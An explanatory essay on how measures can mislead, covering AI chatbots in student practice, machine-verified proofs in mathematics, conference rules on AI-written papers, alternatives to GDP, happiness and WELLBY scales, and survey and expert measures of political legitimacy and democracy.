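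### When help raises scores and lowers learning

A score can also mislead when the work behind it isn't the student's own. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a maths topic and the students then practised problems. Some practised with only their notes and textbook, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a tutoring version. At the end of each session, all the students took an exam without help.

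Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent lower in the exam. Many had simply asked it for the answers. The tutoring version had instructions to give hints instead of solutions, and teachers' notes on common mistakes. Compared with students without AI, its users scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same in the exam.

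The tutoring version largely avoided the harm, but it raised practice scores enormously without measurably raising exam scores. A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both versions were great successes. Students who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so they misjudged their progress too. The exams came straight after practice, so they don't show what students retained months later. Still, it was easy to correct the misleading measure by testing students again without the AI.

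### Mathematics after machine proofs

Research mathematicians now face a similar problem, but with no exam at the end. For generations, nobody could solve a famous problem without new ideas, so a solution was a reliable sign of better understanding. Others then spent years simplifying the proof until it could go into a textbook. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners warn that AI is breaking the connection between solutions and understanding. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They fear that companies racing to announce solutions leave no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work, and that mathematicians will stop passing ideas on to one another. More than 7,200 people signed their declaration within five days.

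A computer can verify a proof without people understanding why the result is true. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, recounts that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's AI model Claude. He published a four-page note and a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone reading one line a second without sleep would need more than six months to finish the proof, and might still not see why the hypothesis is true.

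The organizers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have tried to test understanding directly. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* observes that people can now use AI to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problems, the field or the reasons for studying them. For the 2027 conference, the organizers limited each author to five papers and required a video explaining each one. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to appear and speak for 20 to 30 minutes about the main ideas, the difficulties and why the result matters, though AI may help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

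The rule seems practical. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. If the 99 members of the programme committee divided up the videos, at 20 minutes each, watching every video once would take each member about five and a half hours. But viewers can't question the speaker in a video. The organizers worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers, yet an author could rehearse a script written by an AI model. A ten-minute live interview might reveal more, though it would be harder to schedule. STOC describes its rules as experiments, and nobody yet knows whether they favour authors who understand their work or those who speak well.

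Some mathematicians disagree with the medallists that understanding matters more than solutions. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He doesn't want to tell either group that its temperament is wrong. If a mathematician mainly wants to know whether a statement is true, a checked proof is itself what they value, not a proxy for it. Gowers agrees that people learn from trying. At about 11 he failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but the attempt led him to discover patterns in the differences between successive powers, which he later understood far better than he would have if a teacher had shown them to him.

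Solutions can also advance understanding. A proof or counterexample stops people from spending years on a false conjecture and gives them an argument to study. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, notes that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully understood. He gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. Its proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen sees checked machine proofs as another tool for mathematicians. His example also supports the other side, since a small group of mathematicians has spent decades writing a simpler proof, which they probably wouldn't have done if knowing the result were enough.

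In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) argues that human understanding can deepen even as producing mathematics depends on it less, but he thinks it could also stall if universities don't adapt. This seems more plausible than a guaranteed gain or loss. A solution that nobody studies adds little to human understanding, and whether anyone studies it depends partly on what they gain from it. In the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but complains that mathematicians have long rewarded one another for output. Departments count papers and citations, and young researchers learn to "publish or perish" before their careers begin. If a department gave as much credit for a clear explanation of the Riemann proof as for a new theorem, someone would have a reason to write that explanation. The department's members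 would then have to read the explanations and judge which were clear.

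## Human welfare and the alternatives to GDP

National governments measure production by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year or a quarter. GDP leaves out most unpaid work. A father who looks after his children at home adds nothing to GDP by doing so, but if he takes a job and pays a childminder, GDP rises by the value of both jobs. GDP also doesn't show who gets the income or what a country uses up to earn it. When a country fells a forest, its GDP includes the value of the timber, with no deduction for the loss of the trees.

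Simon Kuznets, who helped design the American national accounts in the 1930s, was well aware of such limits. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, quotes his warning that a nation's welfare "can scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". The UN Secretary-General appointed the group in 2025 to recommend indicators that countries could use alongside GDP. Its members don't want to abandon GDP, because growth has helped people live longer by paying for hospitals and schools. But health doesn't always improve as income grows. GDP in North America grew strongly between 2000 and 2020, while healthy life expectancy there stopped rising in the early 2010s and began to fall even before the COVID-19 pandemic.

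### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI), which the UN Development Programme has published since 1990, keeps income but adds health and education. It turns each of the three into a number between 0 and 1 by comparing a country with a fixed minimum and maximum:

- Health = (life expectancy − 20) / (85 − 20)
- Education = the average of (expected years of schooling / 18) and (mean years of schooling / 15)
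- Income = (ln(income) − ln(100)) / (ln(75,000) − ln(100))

Expected schooling is how long a child starting school today is likely to stay, and mean schooling is how long adults actually stayed. Income is gross national income per person, in dollars that allow for differences in prices between countries. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three numbers, which is the cube root of their product. For India in 2023, the calculation goes like this:

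| Part | India's figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Life expectancy of 72.0 years | 0.800 |
| Education | 13.0 years expected, 6.9 years completed | 0.591 |
| Income | $9,047 per person | 0.681 |
| HDI | Cube root of 0.800 × 0.591 × 0.681 | 0.685 |

The logarithm (ln) makes each doubling of income count the same. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 adds about 0.10 to the income score, and so does going from $20,000 to $40,000. This reflects the idea that an extra thousand dollars does more for poor people than for rich ones. The geometric mean penalizes uneven results. A country that scores 0.7 on all three parts has an HDI of 0.7, while one that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has the same ordinary average but an HDI of 0.62.

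These choices implicitly put a price on life. One more year of life expectancy would raise India's HDI about as much as an extra $820 of income per person. In a country with a life expectancy of 83 and an income of $70,000, the equivalent is about $7,700, mostly because the HDI uses the logarithm of income, so a rich country needs many more dollars to raise its income score by the same amount. Few people would defend the idea that a year of life matters nine times as much in a rich country, but the index can be used without defending it. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP accepts that equal weights are transparent and easy to explain, but calls them "essentially arbitrary".

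### Dashboards

In 2009 a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi urged governments to shift their attention from measuring production to measuring people's wellbeing, and to assess whether that wellbeing could last. It objected to combining the two measurements into one number. A car's dashboard shows speed and remaining fuel separately because the driver needs to know both, and a meter that added them together would be useless.

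The UN group, whose members include Stiglitz, proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators, nearly half of them taken from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

| Part of the dashboard | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Peace, human rights and respect for the planet | 5 | Deaths in conflict; violence against women by partners |
| Current wellbeing | 14 | Healthy life expectancy; life satisfaction; loneliness |
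| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1 per cent; women's hourly pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people; land, water and other natural assets |

Some of these proxies capture only a small part of what they stand for. The share of people who say that most people can be trusted represents a society's entire social capital, and the share of rural people who live within 2 kilometres of an all-season road represents inequality between regions. The group also says that nobody can meaningfully reduce torture or forced disappearances to a metric, and that countries need qualitative monitoring and strong institutions in addition to metrics.

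Dashboards are also slow. Several of the 31 indicators appear two to four years late, so a government could lose an election before it learned whether its policies had reduced loneliness. Statisticians publish GDP every quarter, which the group thinks partly explains its influence.

If life expectancy rises while trust falls, a dashboard doesn't show whether the country is better off overall. The group therefore wanted one or more headline numbers as well, but its members could not agree on any. One option they considered was household income adjusted for inequality. A simple version multiplies income by (1 − G) and divides it by (1 − R), where G is the country's Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, and R is a fixed reference value. If R is 0.36, a country with an average income of $20,000 and a Gini index of 0.52 would score $15,000. A broader option would also reduce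 the score for poor health or a dirty environment, but that requires knowing, for example, how much income people would give up for cleaner air, and researchers don't yet have good estimates for most such trade-offs.

### Life satisfaction and the WELLBY

Surveys of life satisfaction let respondents decide how much each part of their lives counts. In the British version, they answer the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" on a scale from 0 to 10. This avoids the fixed weights that worry Alexandrova, but it assumes that people's satisfaction with their lives is a good guide to how well their lives are going.

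Economists use people's ratings of their life satisfaction to compare policies. A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction for one year. If a debt advice service raises the satisfaction of 200 people by half a point for two years, it produces 200 WELLBYs. UK Treasury guidance from 2021 valued a WELLBY at about £13,000 in 2019 prices, so the service would be worth about £2.6 million.

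This calculation requires an interval scale, on which a rise from 3 to 4 is as large as a rise from 7 to 8. A 7 also has to mean the same thing for different people and from one year to the next.

### The case against averaging happiness

Economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang attacked these assumptions in *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019), an influential article about surveys that offer a few ordered answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Such answers are only ordinal, and they don't show how much happiness varies among people who choose the same one. If two people answer "very happy", one might be mildly cheerful and the other ecstatic.

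Without further assumptions, researchers can say which of two groups is happier on average only under conditions that almost never hold. On a three-point scale, for instance, the conditions require that nobody in the happier group chooses the lowest answer and nobody in the other group chooses the highest. In a 2018 paper, Bond and Lang checked nine well-known findings about happiness, and none met the conditions. In one international survey, no Malaysian respondent chose "not at all happy", but respondents from every other country used every category.

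Researchers usually assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Suppose that group A has an average of 0.6 and group B an average of 0.5, but happiness varies more in B, with a standard deviation of 1.5 compared with 1. On this scale, A is happier on average. Replacing every level of happiness h with eʰ keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the distances near the top. A's average becomes e^(0.6 + 1²/2), or about 3.0, and B's becomes e^(0.5 + 1.5²/2), or about 5.1. B is now happier on average because it has more people at the top, and the new scale gives them more weight.

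A gentler stretch would have been enough. If one replaces h with e^(ch), a larger c stretches the top more, and the order of the two groups reverses once c exceeds

2(μ_A − μ_B) / (σ_B² − σ_A²),

where μ is a group's average and σ its standard deviation. In the example this is 0.16. If B had started ahead, stretching the bottom of the scale instead would have reversed the result. The ranking is safe from such changes only if both groups have exactly the same spread, and Bond and Lang rejected that hypothesis in every case they tested.

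Stretching one end of a happiness scale can greatly change how countries rank. Using a survey of 59 countries, Bond and Lang stretched the top of the scale until happiness in an average country was as unequal as wealth in the United States, and Nigeria ranked first. When they stretched the bottom by the same amount, Nigeria ranked last, though Uzbekistan stayed in the top ten both times.

A much smaller change to the happiness scale can matter for economic policy. On the usual assumptions, European data suggest that a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment harms happiness as much as a 1.73-point rise in inflation. Bond and Lang found that modestly stretching the top of the scale made a one-point rise in either equally harmful. Stretching the bottom made a one-point rise in unemployment as harmful as a rise of about 2.1 points in inflation, perhaps because unemployment mostly hurts people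 who are already unhappy. They note that stretching the bottom is equivalent to giving the least happy more weight. So people who disagree about the shape of the scale can also be disagreeing about whose happiness should count most.

### The case for trusting the numbers

Bond and Lang show what could be true of happiness scales, but not how people use them. Nobody has shown that happiness is distributed like American wealth. Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, argues that the useful question is how close people come to equal steps, since a scale with slightly unequal steps may still give the right answer. He argues that they might come close because someone who wants others to understand a rating of 7 will use the scale as they expect others to use it, and equal steps are an obvious choice. Plant concludes that plausible errors would change few findings,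 though they might slightly alter the ranking of countries and reverse a finding about whether men or women are happier. His argument is about how it would be rational to use the scales, so it still needs evidence that people use them that way.

Some of that evidence comes from people's later behaviour. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used about 700,000 observations from long-running surveys in Britain, Germany and Australia. They tested whether people's satisfaction with their homes, partners, jobs and health in one year predicted moving house, separating, changing jobs or going into hospital by the next. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction rating predicted these events better than a set of economic and social variables that included income, education and marital status, though many of the margins were small. For separations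 in Australia, the satisfaction rating explained 19.3 per cent of the variation and the other variables 19.1 per cent.

The relationship was also close to a straight line in most cases, so each extra point of satisfaction went with a similar fall in the chance of leaving. It held when the researchers followed the same people over time and allowed for changes in their circumstances. This is good evidence that the numbers aren't arbitrary. But it shows that each point on the scale marks an equal change in feeling only if the chance of quitting a job falls in equal steps as people feel better about it. If it doesn't, an uneven scale and a curved relationship between feelings and quitting could together produce a straight line. The study also used satisfaction with particular parts of life, and it did not compare happiness between countries.

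### How people use the scales

More recently, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States about the steps directly (*Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, 2025, revised June 2026). Participants rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then moved a slider for each number along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The sliders started in random places so that the display did not suggest an answer. Participants also had to pass a test of whether they understood the task.

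Kaiser and Lepinteur scored how unevenly each person spaced the steps of the scale, from 0 for equal steps to 1 if a single step covered the whole distance. The average was 0.17 in their preferred analysis, which allowed for people who didn't bother to move the sliders far enough. About 36 per cent of participants said they had meant the steps to be equal. As a check, they asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 10 and then give their exact height. The average score for height was 0.14.

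They call this mildly uneven, but a scale would also score 0.17 if half its steps were three times as large as the other half. The unevenness seems to differ from person to person with little pattern, so much of it may cancel out in large groups.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers on wellbeing. If researchers allow any relabelling that preserves the order, they can reverse the direction of about 60 per cent of these estimates. If they allow only relabellings about as uneven as the ones people actually use, the share falls to 25 per cent. Among the estimates on which papers based their conclusions, almost none that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level could be reversed this way. So Bond and Lang are right that relabelling can reverse results, but most well-supported findings about whether something raises or lowers life satisfaction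 seem safe.

Findings about the sizes of effects are less secure. Even plausible relabellings substantially changed how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. This is a serious problem for the WELLBY, which is meant to compare the sizes of effects. A government can be fairly confident that unemployment lowers life satisfaction, but less confident that a job scheme produces more WELLBYs per pound than a mental health service.

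Even if the steps on a life satisfaction scale are equal in size, they might not be equally valuable. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), participants rated the lives of fictional characters and chose between gambles that determined which life they would get. Their choices showed an aversion to inequality, whatever their politics. This suggests that many people would give a point more weight when it goes to someone with low satisfaction, whereas the standard WELLBY counts every point the same.

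### Comparing people and decades

Equal steps also don't guarantee that two people mean the same thing by a 7. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tested this with questions that have the same objective answer for everyone, so that different ratings must reflect different uses of the scale. The differences among about 3,350 online workers were substantial and related to demographic characteristics. Because of that relationship, a larger sample won't cancel them, which makes them a more serious problem than the uneven steps that Kaiser and Lepinteur found. If older people tend to give higher ratings for the same thing, a survey will make them look more satisfied with life than they are.

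People may also change how they use the scale over time. Americans became much richer in the second half of the twentieth century without reporting much more happiness, a pattern known as the Easterlin paradox after the economist Richard Easterlin. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) propose that people kept adjusting the scale to their new circumstances. They compare how people rated their lives at the time with how people later rated the same period. Suppose people rated their lives a 7 in one decade, but ten years later they rate that earlier time a 5. One explanation is that a 7 now stands for a better life than it used to.

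After correcting for this, Prati and Senik find that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, on a par with GDP and health. They apply the same idea to the puzzling finding that Ukrainians report about as much life satisfaction as they did before the war. But the correction depends on memory, and people who like to believe they have made progress may remember the past as worse than it was. Whether a country's wellbeing appears to have risen or fallen over fifty years can therefore depend on whether researchers trust what people reported at the time or what they remember later.

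Shifting scales could also distort the evaluation of charities. *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation* gives the hypothetical example of a therapy programme whose clients' reported life satisfaction rises from 5 to 5.5. If they later say that their old 5 was really a 3, the gain was 2.5 points rather than 0.5. A randomized trial would solve the problem if everyone's scale shifted equally, because the comparison group's scale would shift too, but not if the therapy itself changed what people expect from life.

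Bond and Lang drew a different practical lesson from their doubts. Medical Xpress (2019) quotes Lang as preferring indicators such as suicide, illness, length of life and environmental damage, and Bond as calling a single summary score "a really seductive thing". Suicide statistics avoid the problem of rating scales, but they reveal little about the millions of people who are lonely or bored and will never kill themselves, so researchers have to ask people how they feel.

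### Accuracy and other aims

People who design a measure want more from it than accuracy. In a 2025 paper on economic inequality, Basso and Alexandrova described four kinds of considerations, which they call drivers, that shape a measure. Some are about knowledge, such as whether the measure captures the concept it is meant to measure, and others are ethical, such as whether it respects the people it describes. Practical drivers include cost and ease of communication, while metrological ones include whether a measure works the same way everywhere. Improving a measure in one respect often makes it worse in another.

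*Between Thickness and Comparability*, a conference abstract, applies this idea to the World Happiness Report, which ranks countries every year using one question. It asks people to place their lives on an imaginary ladder with steps from 0 to 10. The question is cheap to ask, easy to translate and easy to turn into a headline, but it doesn't reveal whether people were thinking about family, salary or something else when they answered. The report also publishes six factors, such as income and social support, but uses them to explain the answers, not to define wellbeing. The abstract argues that the report has given up too much for this simplicity, and suggests adding a few explicit dimensions of a good life and showing them separately.

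The Global Flourishing Study does something similar on a large scale. Researchers at Harvard and Baylor universities, working with the polling company Gallup, are following more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. Their main measure covers happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. In the first results, published in 2025, Indonesia had the highest average and Japan the lowest, yet the World Happiness Report for the same year ranked Japan above Indonesia. A likely explanation is that wealth counts for more when people judge their position on a ladder, as they do for the World Happiness Report, than when they answer questions about meaning and friendship. A Japanese habit of choosing low numbers is a less likely explanation, since it should affect both surveys. Neither ranking is simply wrong, but a government that wanted to learn from the happiest country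 would choose a different one depending on which ranking it used.

Other researchers have given up worldwide comparison to focus on what welfare means for particular groups. Mark Fabian, Anna Alexandrova and colleagues worked with Turn2us, a British charity that helps people in financial hardship, to develop an account of what thriving means for its clients. They developed it with the charity's staff and people who had lived through hardship, instead of choosing a standard questionnaire. This follows Alexandrova's proposal that the people affected should help choose the definition, because they can raise things that experts overlook.

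It also takes much more time than adding a standard question to a form. A charity that uses its own measure can't easily show donors whether it does more good than another charity, and the clients with enough time and energy to attend meetings may differ from those in the most trouble. These drawbacks seem acceptable when a charity wants to improve its own services, since it mainly needs to know what matters to the people it serves. But a finance ministry deciding whether to fund debt advice or hip operations needs a common measure, even a crude one.

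### Whether the new measures have changed decisions

Official work on alternatives to GDP has sped up. The UN group presented its report in May 2026, and governments then began negotiating what to do with it. In September, a paper summarizing more than 160 submissions found that governments and other contributors still disagreed about whether to have no headline number, a few, or a single index (United Nations, 2026). Talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia, aiming for a General Assembly resolution.

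Some countries already collect the data. At a UN event in July 2026, Mexico reported that it had matched 21 of the 31 proposed indicators to its own, and Britain reported that it tracks 59 indicators of wellbeing. Britain also changed its list after the pandemic exposed gaps, and now focuses more on inequality in pay and unpaid care. These changes in measurement are not evidence that governments have spent money differently as a result.

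New Zealand went further in 2019, when its government presented a "wellbeing budget" that included NZ$1.9 billion for mental health. But an official inquiry had called for a major expansion of mental health services the year before, so the government might have provided the money without the new framework. To find out whether a measure changed a decision, researchers would need to know what ministers would have done without it, which they can rarely learn from budget documents. The effect of the British WELLBY is easier to study in principle, because an analyst could work out which projects pass a cost-benefit test only when life satisfaction is counted, although ministers may still ignore the test.

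A measure has a more definite effect when a rule ties benefits to it. The UN classifies countries as least developed using income per person, an index of health and education, and an index of economic and environmental vulnerability. Countries in this category get easier access to export markets. A country normally leaves the category only after it has met the standards for two of the three measures in two successive reviews, so a measure other than income can determine whether its exporters pay higher tariffs.

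The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP wants wellbeing to influence more decisions of this kind, including how international organizations classify countries and distribute finance. This would give governments a stronger reason to improve people's lives, but also to manipulate the figures. Life expectancy is fairly hard to fake where officials register deaths properly. Life satisfaction would be easier to manipulate, since a government that runs its own survey could raise the average by placing the question among more cheerful ones.

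## Political legitimacy, trust and the quality of democracy

Governments have even more reason to influence surveys about themselves than surveys about happiness, because they can cite high approval as proof that they are legitimate. A government is legitimate in the normative sense if it has a right to rule. It is legitimate in the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, if people believe it has that right. Surveys can measure this belief, but not whether it is correct. Subjects who have never heard of any alternative may believe in their king's right to rule even if he has none, and the losers of a fair election may deny that the winner has that right.

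### Why belief does not settle the right to rule

In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the political theorist David Beetham objected that if legitimacy were only a belief, a government could acquire it through good public relations. In his view, power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from people believing that it is legitimate. He set three conditions:

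1. Rulers gain and use power according to established rules.
2. Beliefs that rulers and ruled share can justify those rules.
3. The ruled express consent through their actions, for example by voting.

Suppose 80 per cent of a country's people approve of their president, and 90 per cent think presidents should leave after two terms. If the president persuades a friendly court to reinterpret the constitution and begins a third term, his staying in office conflicts with the people's own standards, even though he is popular. A survey can reveal those standards, but someone still has to compare them with what the president did.

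Beetham wrote as a social scientist, and his account doesn't fully settle the normative question either. If all the men and women in a society believed that women should not vote, a government elected only by men might meet his conditions. Many philosophers would still deny that it had a right to rule women. That disagreement would be about political morality, so surveying more people wouldn't resolve it.

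### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, thinks people should aim to trust those who are trustworthy, meaning competent, honest and reliable, and to distrust those who are not, rather than simply to trust more. Bernard Madoff's investors trusted him for years while he ran an enormous fraud, so they would have rated him highly in a 2007 survey of trust.

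A fall in trust can therefore be good news. If a ministry hides that a city's water is contaminated and a newspaper exposes it, trust in the ministry should fall. A government that tracked only trust would have a reason to silence the newspaper. To judge whether trust is deserved, people need separate evidence of how officials behave, such as audits, court records and checks of ministers' past statements. O'Neill warned in her lectures that this evidence can mislead too, because institutions often choose performance indicators for convenience.

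### How fear distorts answers

Surveys usually ask about trust directly. Since 1958, American pollsters have asked how often people trust the government in Washington to do what is right. The share answering "just about always" or "most of the time" was 77 per cent in 1964 and 22 per cent in 2024. Political scientists also try to separate approval of the current leaders from support for the system of government, since someone can despise a president and still want the next one to be elected.

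In a country that punishes dissent, people may lie about both. A list experiment lets them answer without revealing their own view. To study support for Vladimir Putin, for example, researchers can proceed like this:

1. They divide respondents into two groups at random.
2. They show one group a list of three other politicians and ask how many of them, not which ones, each person supports.
3. They show the other group the same list with Putin added, and ask the same question.
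4. They subtract the first group's average from the second's.

If the averages are 1.1 and 1.9, the difference of 0.8 implies that 80 per cent support Putin. Someone who answers "two" hasn't revealed whether Putin is one of the two. But an opponent of Putin who supports nobody on the list must answer "zero" to be honest, which reveals their opposition. If such people say "one" instead, the estimate is too high. People may also undercount when a list is longer, which would make the estimate too low.

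The method is also imprecise. With 800 people in each group and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with about 2 for asking all 1,600 directly. A small gap between the two methods' estimates is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

Timothy Frye and colleagues ran list experiments in Russia in early 2015, about a year after the annexation of Crimea. They estimated Putin's support at about 80 per cent, within 10 points of the figure from direct questions, and concluded that his popularity was largely real. In later experiments they found a wider gap, but warned that undercounting made it hard to interpret. Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub asked Russians about the war in Ukraine in 2022. When asked directly, 68 per cent said they supported it, while a list experiment put support at 53 per cent.

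Results from China suggest much more concealment than those from Russia in 2015. In two surveys in 2020, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90 per cent of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did in list experiments. The difference between the countries could reflect greater fear in China, but the surveys also differed in their samples and questions. People may also exaggerate their support to seem patriotic, so a gap between the two methods doesn't prove fear. Even an honest answer may depend on what the state has allowed someone to read.

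### How V-Dem turns judgments into scores

Researchers can ask specialists how a government behaves, rather than asking citizens what they think of it. The largest project of this kind is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. About five of them, working independently, rate each aspect of a country's politics for each year. For example, they rate how free people are from political killings on a scale from 0, when killings are systematic, to 4, when there are none. Nobody can look up the correct rating, because governments hide such killings.

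Experts also use the scale differently. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, explain how the project adjusts for this. They assume that each country has a true level, z, on a continuous scale, and that an expert perceives z with some error of typical size σ. Each expert also has personal thresholds, τ, that divide the scale into categories. The probability that an expert chooses category k is

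F((τₖ − z)/σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z)/σ),

where F gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. Suppose z is 0.5 and σ is 0.5 for two experts. A lenient one gives the top rating to anything that seems above 0.3, and a strict one only to what seems above 1. The lenient expert will give this country the top rating about 66 per cent of the time, and the strict one about 16 per cent, although they are looking at the same country and are equally careful.

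V-Dem's model uses the experts' ratings to jointly estimate the countries' levels and the experts' thresholds and errors. It gives less weight to experts with large errors, and reports a range for each score that is wider when the experts disagree. But most experts rate only one country, which makes it hard to tell a strict expert from a bad government. So V-Dem also asks experts to rate vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional cases. If two experts read the same vignette and one gives a lower rating, that expert is probably stricter.

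V-Dem then combines the scores into indices. Its Electoral Democracy Index has five parts. Two of them, who has the right to vote and whether officials are elected, are largely factual. The other three, which depend on experts, are clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. The Liberal Democracy Index adds civil liberties, the rule of law and the ability of courts and parliament to restrain the government.

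These adjustments correct for differences between experts better than for errors they share. If four experts overlook a subtle form of censorship and a fifth notices it, the model may treat the fifth as unreliable. If all five gradually become stricter, the country's score will fall even if nothing there has changed.

### The dispute over democratic decline

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng argued that a shift of this kind might explain at least part of the apparent worldwide decline of democracy. Expert scores had fallen modestly over the previous decade, although many scholars and journalists described the fall as dramatic. Little and Meng mostly did not find the same decline in indicators that require little judgment.

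| Indicator | Worldwide trend |
|---|---|
| Elections that the governing party loses | No clear trend since about 2000 |
| Winners' share of votes or seats | Falling slightly |
| Index of whether several parties can compete | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
| Leaders' attempts to evade term limits | 60 attempts in 234 cases from 2000 to 2018, with no clear trend |
| Journalists in jail | Rising since about 2000 |
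| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

In Little and Meng's account, the change in a country's expert score equals the real change plus any change in the bias that experts share, and the score alone can't separate the two. News coverage of democratic decline grew rapidly in the 2010s, and experts who read it may have begun to judge the same behaviour more harshly. Little and Meng accept that leaders may instead have turned to subtler methods that the study's indicators miss. But they ask why leaders don't win elections more often if they have become better at rigging politics.

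Knutsen, Marquardt and eight other members of the V-Dem project replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that coding "objective" facts also takes judgment. In one of the election datasets Little and Meng used, two coders agreed on average in 83 per cent of the cases checked. More importantly, a reliable indicator need not be valid. Coders could reliably record whether a country has "democratic" in its name, for example, but that indicator would count North Korea as a democracy.

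Knutsen and colleagues also object that several of the indicators in Little and Meng's index set a very low bar. On one seven-level scale of competition in legislatures, opposition parties hold no seats at any of the first five levels. A government could harass opponents and take over television stations without dropping a level. Formal limits on leaders also do not always restrain them. Knutsen and colleagues note that Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted term limits in Turkey while centralizing power, and the index would count those limits in his favour.

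The index has another weakness when soldiers abolish elections. For some indicators, Little and Meng used each country's most recent election if it took place within the past six years. After a coup, a country can therefore keep its old result for years and then drop out of the average, when it should lower the average. Most of their data end in 2020 or 2021, and several coups followed, so this weakness matters more now.

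The V-Dem team then looked for signs that its experts had grown more pessimistic. Experts can revise their old ratings, so if they had become stricter, some should have lowered them. Fewer than 1.4 per cent changed any relevant rating from 2019 onwards, and those who did were not consistently more pessimistic. Between 2012 and 2022, electoral democracy clearly fell in 32 countries and rose in 11, while more than 100 showed no significant change. General pessimism should have affected countries more evenly, though it might be strongest where the news was already bad. Knutsen and colleagues concede that their model probably couldn't correct the ratings if all of a country's experts became stricter together.

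Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested whether thinking about democracy's global decline makes experts rate their own country more harshly. Their experiment covered 334 V-Dem experts, 88 per cent of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. The researchers asked roughly half the experts about the global trend before asking about their own country, and asked the rest in the opposite order. On a scale from 0 (large decline) to 1 (large improvement), those asked about the world first rated their country's democratic trend at 0.31 on average, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a comparison question about the quality of local restaurants, asking the global question first did lower ratings, by 0.08.

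Marquardt and colleagues seem to overstate this result when they take it as a sign that experts can keep global pessimism out of judgments about their own subject. The margin of error for the democracy question ran from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so it includes an effect as large as the one on restaurants. Changing the order of two questions also only weakly imitates the effect of years of alarming news, which both groups had already read. In a separate analysis, experts' past ratings of their countries followed their views of local trends more closely than their views of global ones, which is somewhat reassuring.

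Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024) tried to combine the two approaches in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, using observable facts to predict the scores of three well-known indices. They found some decline, but it began later and was milder than in some of the original indices. Responding to critics in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng write that none of the tests so far directly measures whether experts' standards have changed over time.

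### The latest findings

V-Dem's newest annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), sounds much more alarming than this dispute would suggest. It counts 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 that are becoming more democratic. It also reports that 74 per cent of the world's people live under autocracies, and that democracy for the average person is back to its 1978 level.

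The size of the decline in liberal democracy depends heavily on how one weights countries. The average is 10 per cent below its 2012 peak and back to its 1995 level if every country counts equally, but 30 per cent below its 2003 peak if countries are weighted by population. V-Dem classes India, which has more than a sixth of the world's population, as an autocracy. Classing India as a democracy instead would reduce the share of people living under autocracies from 74 to about 56 per cent.

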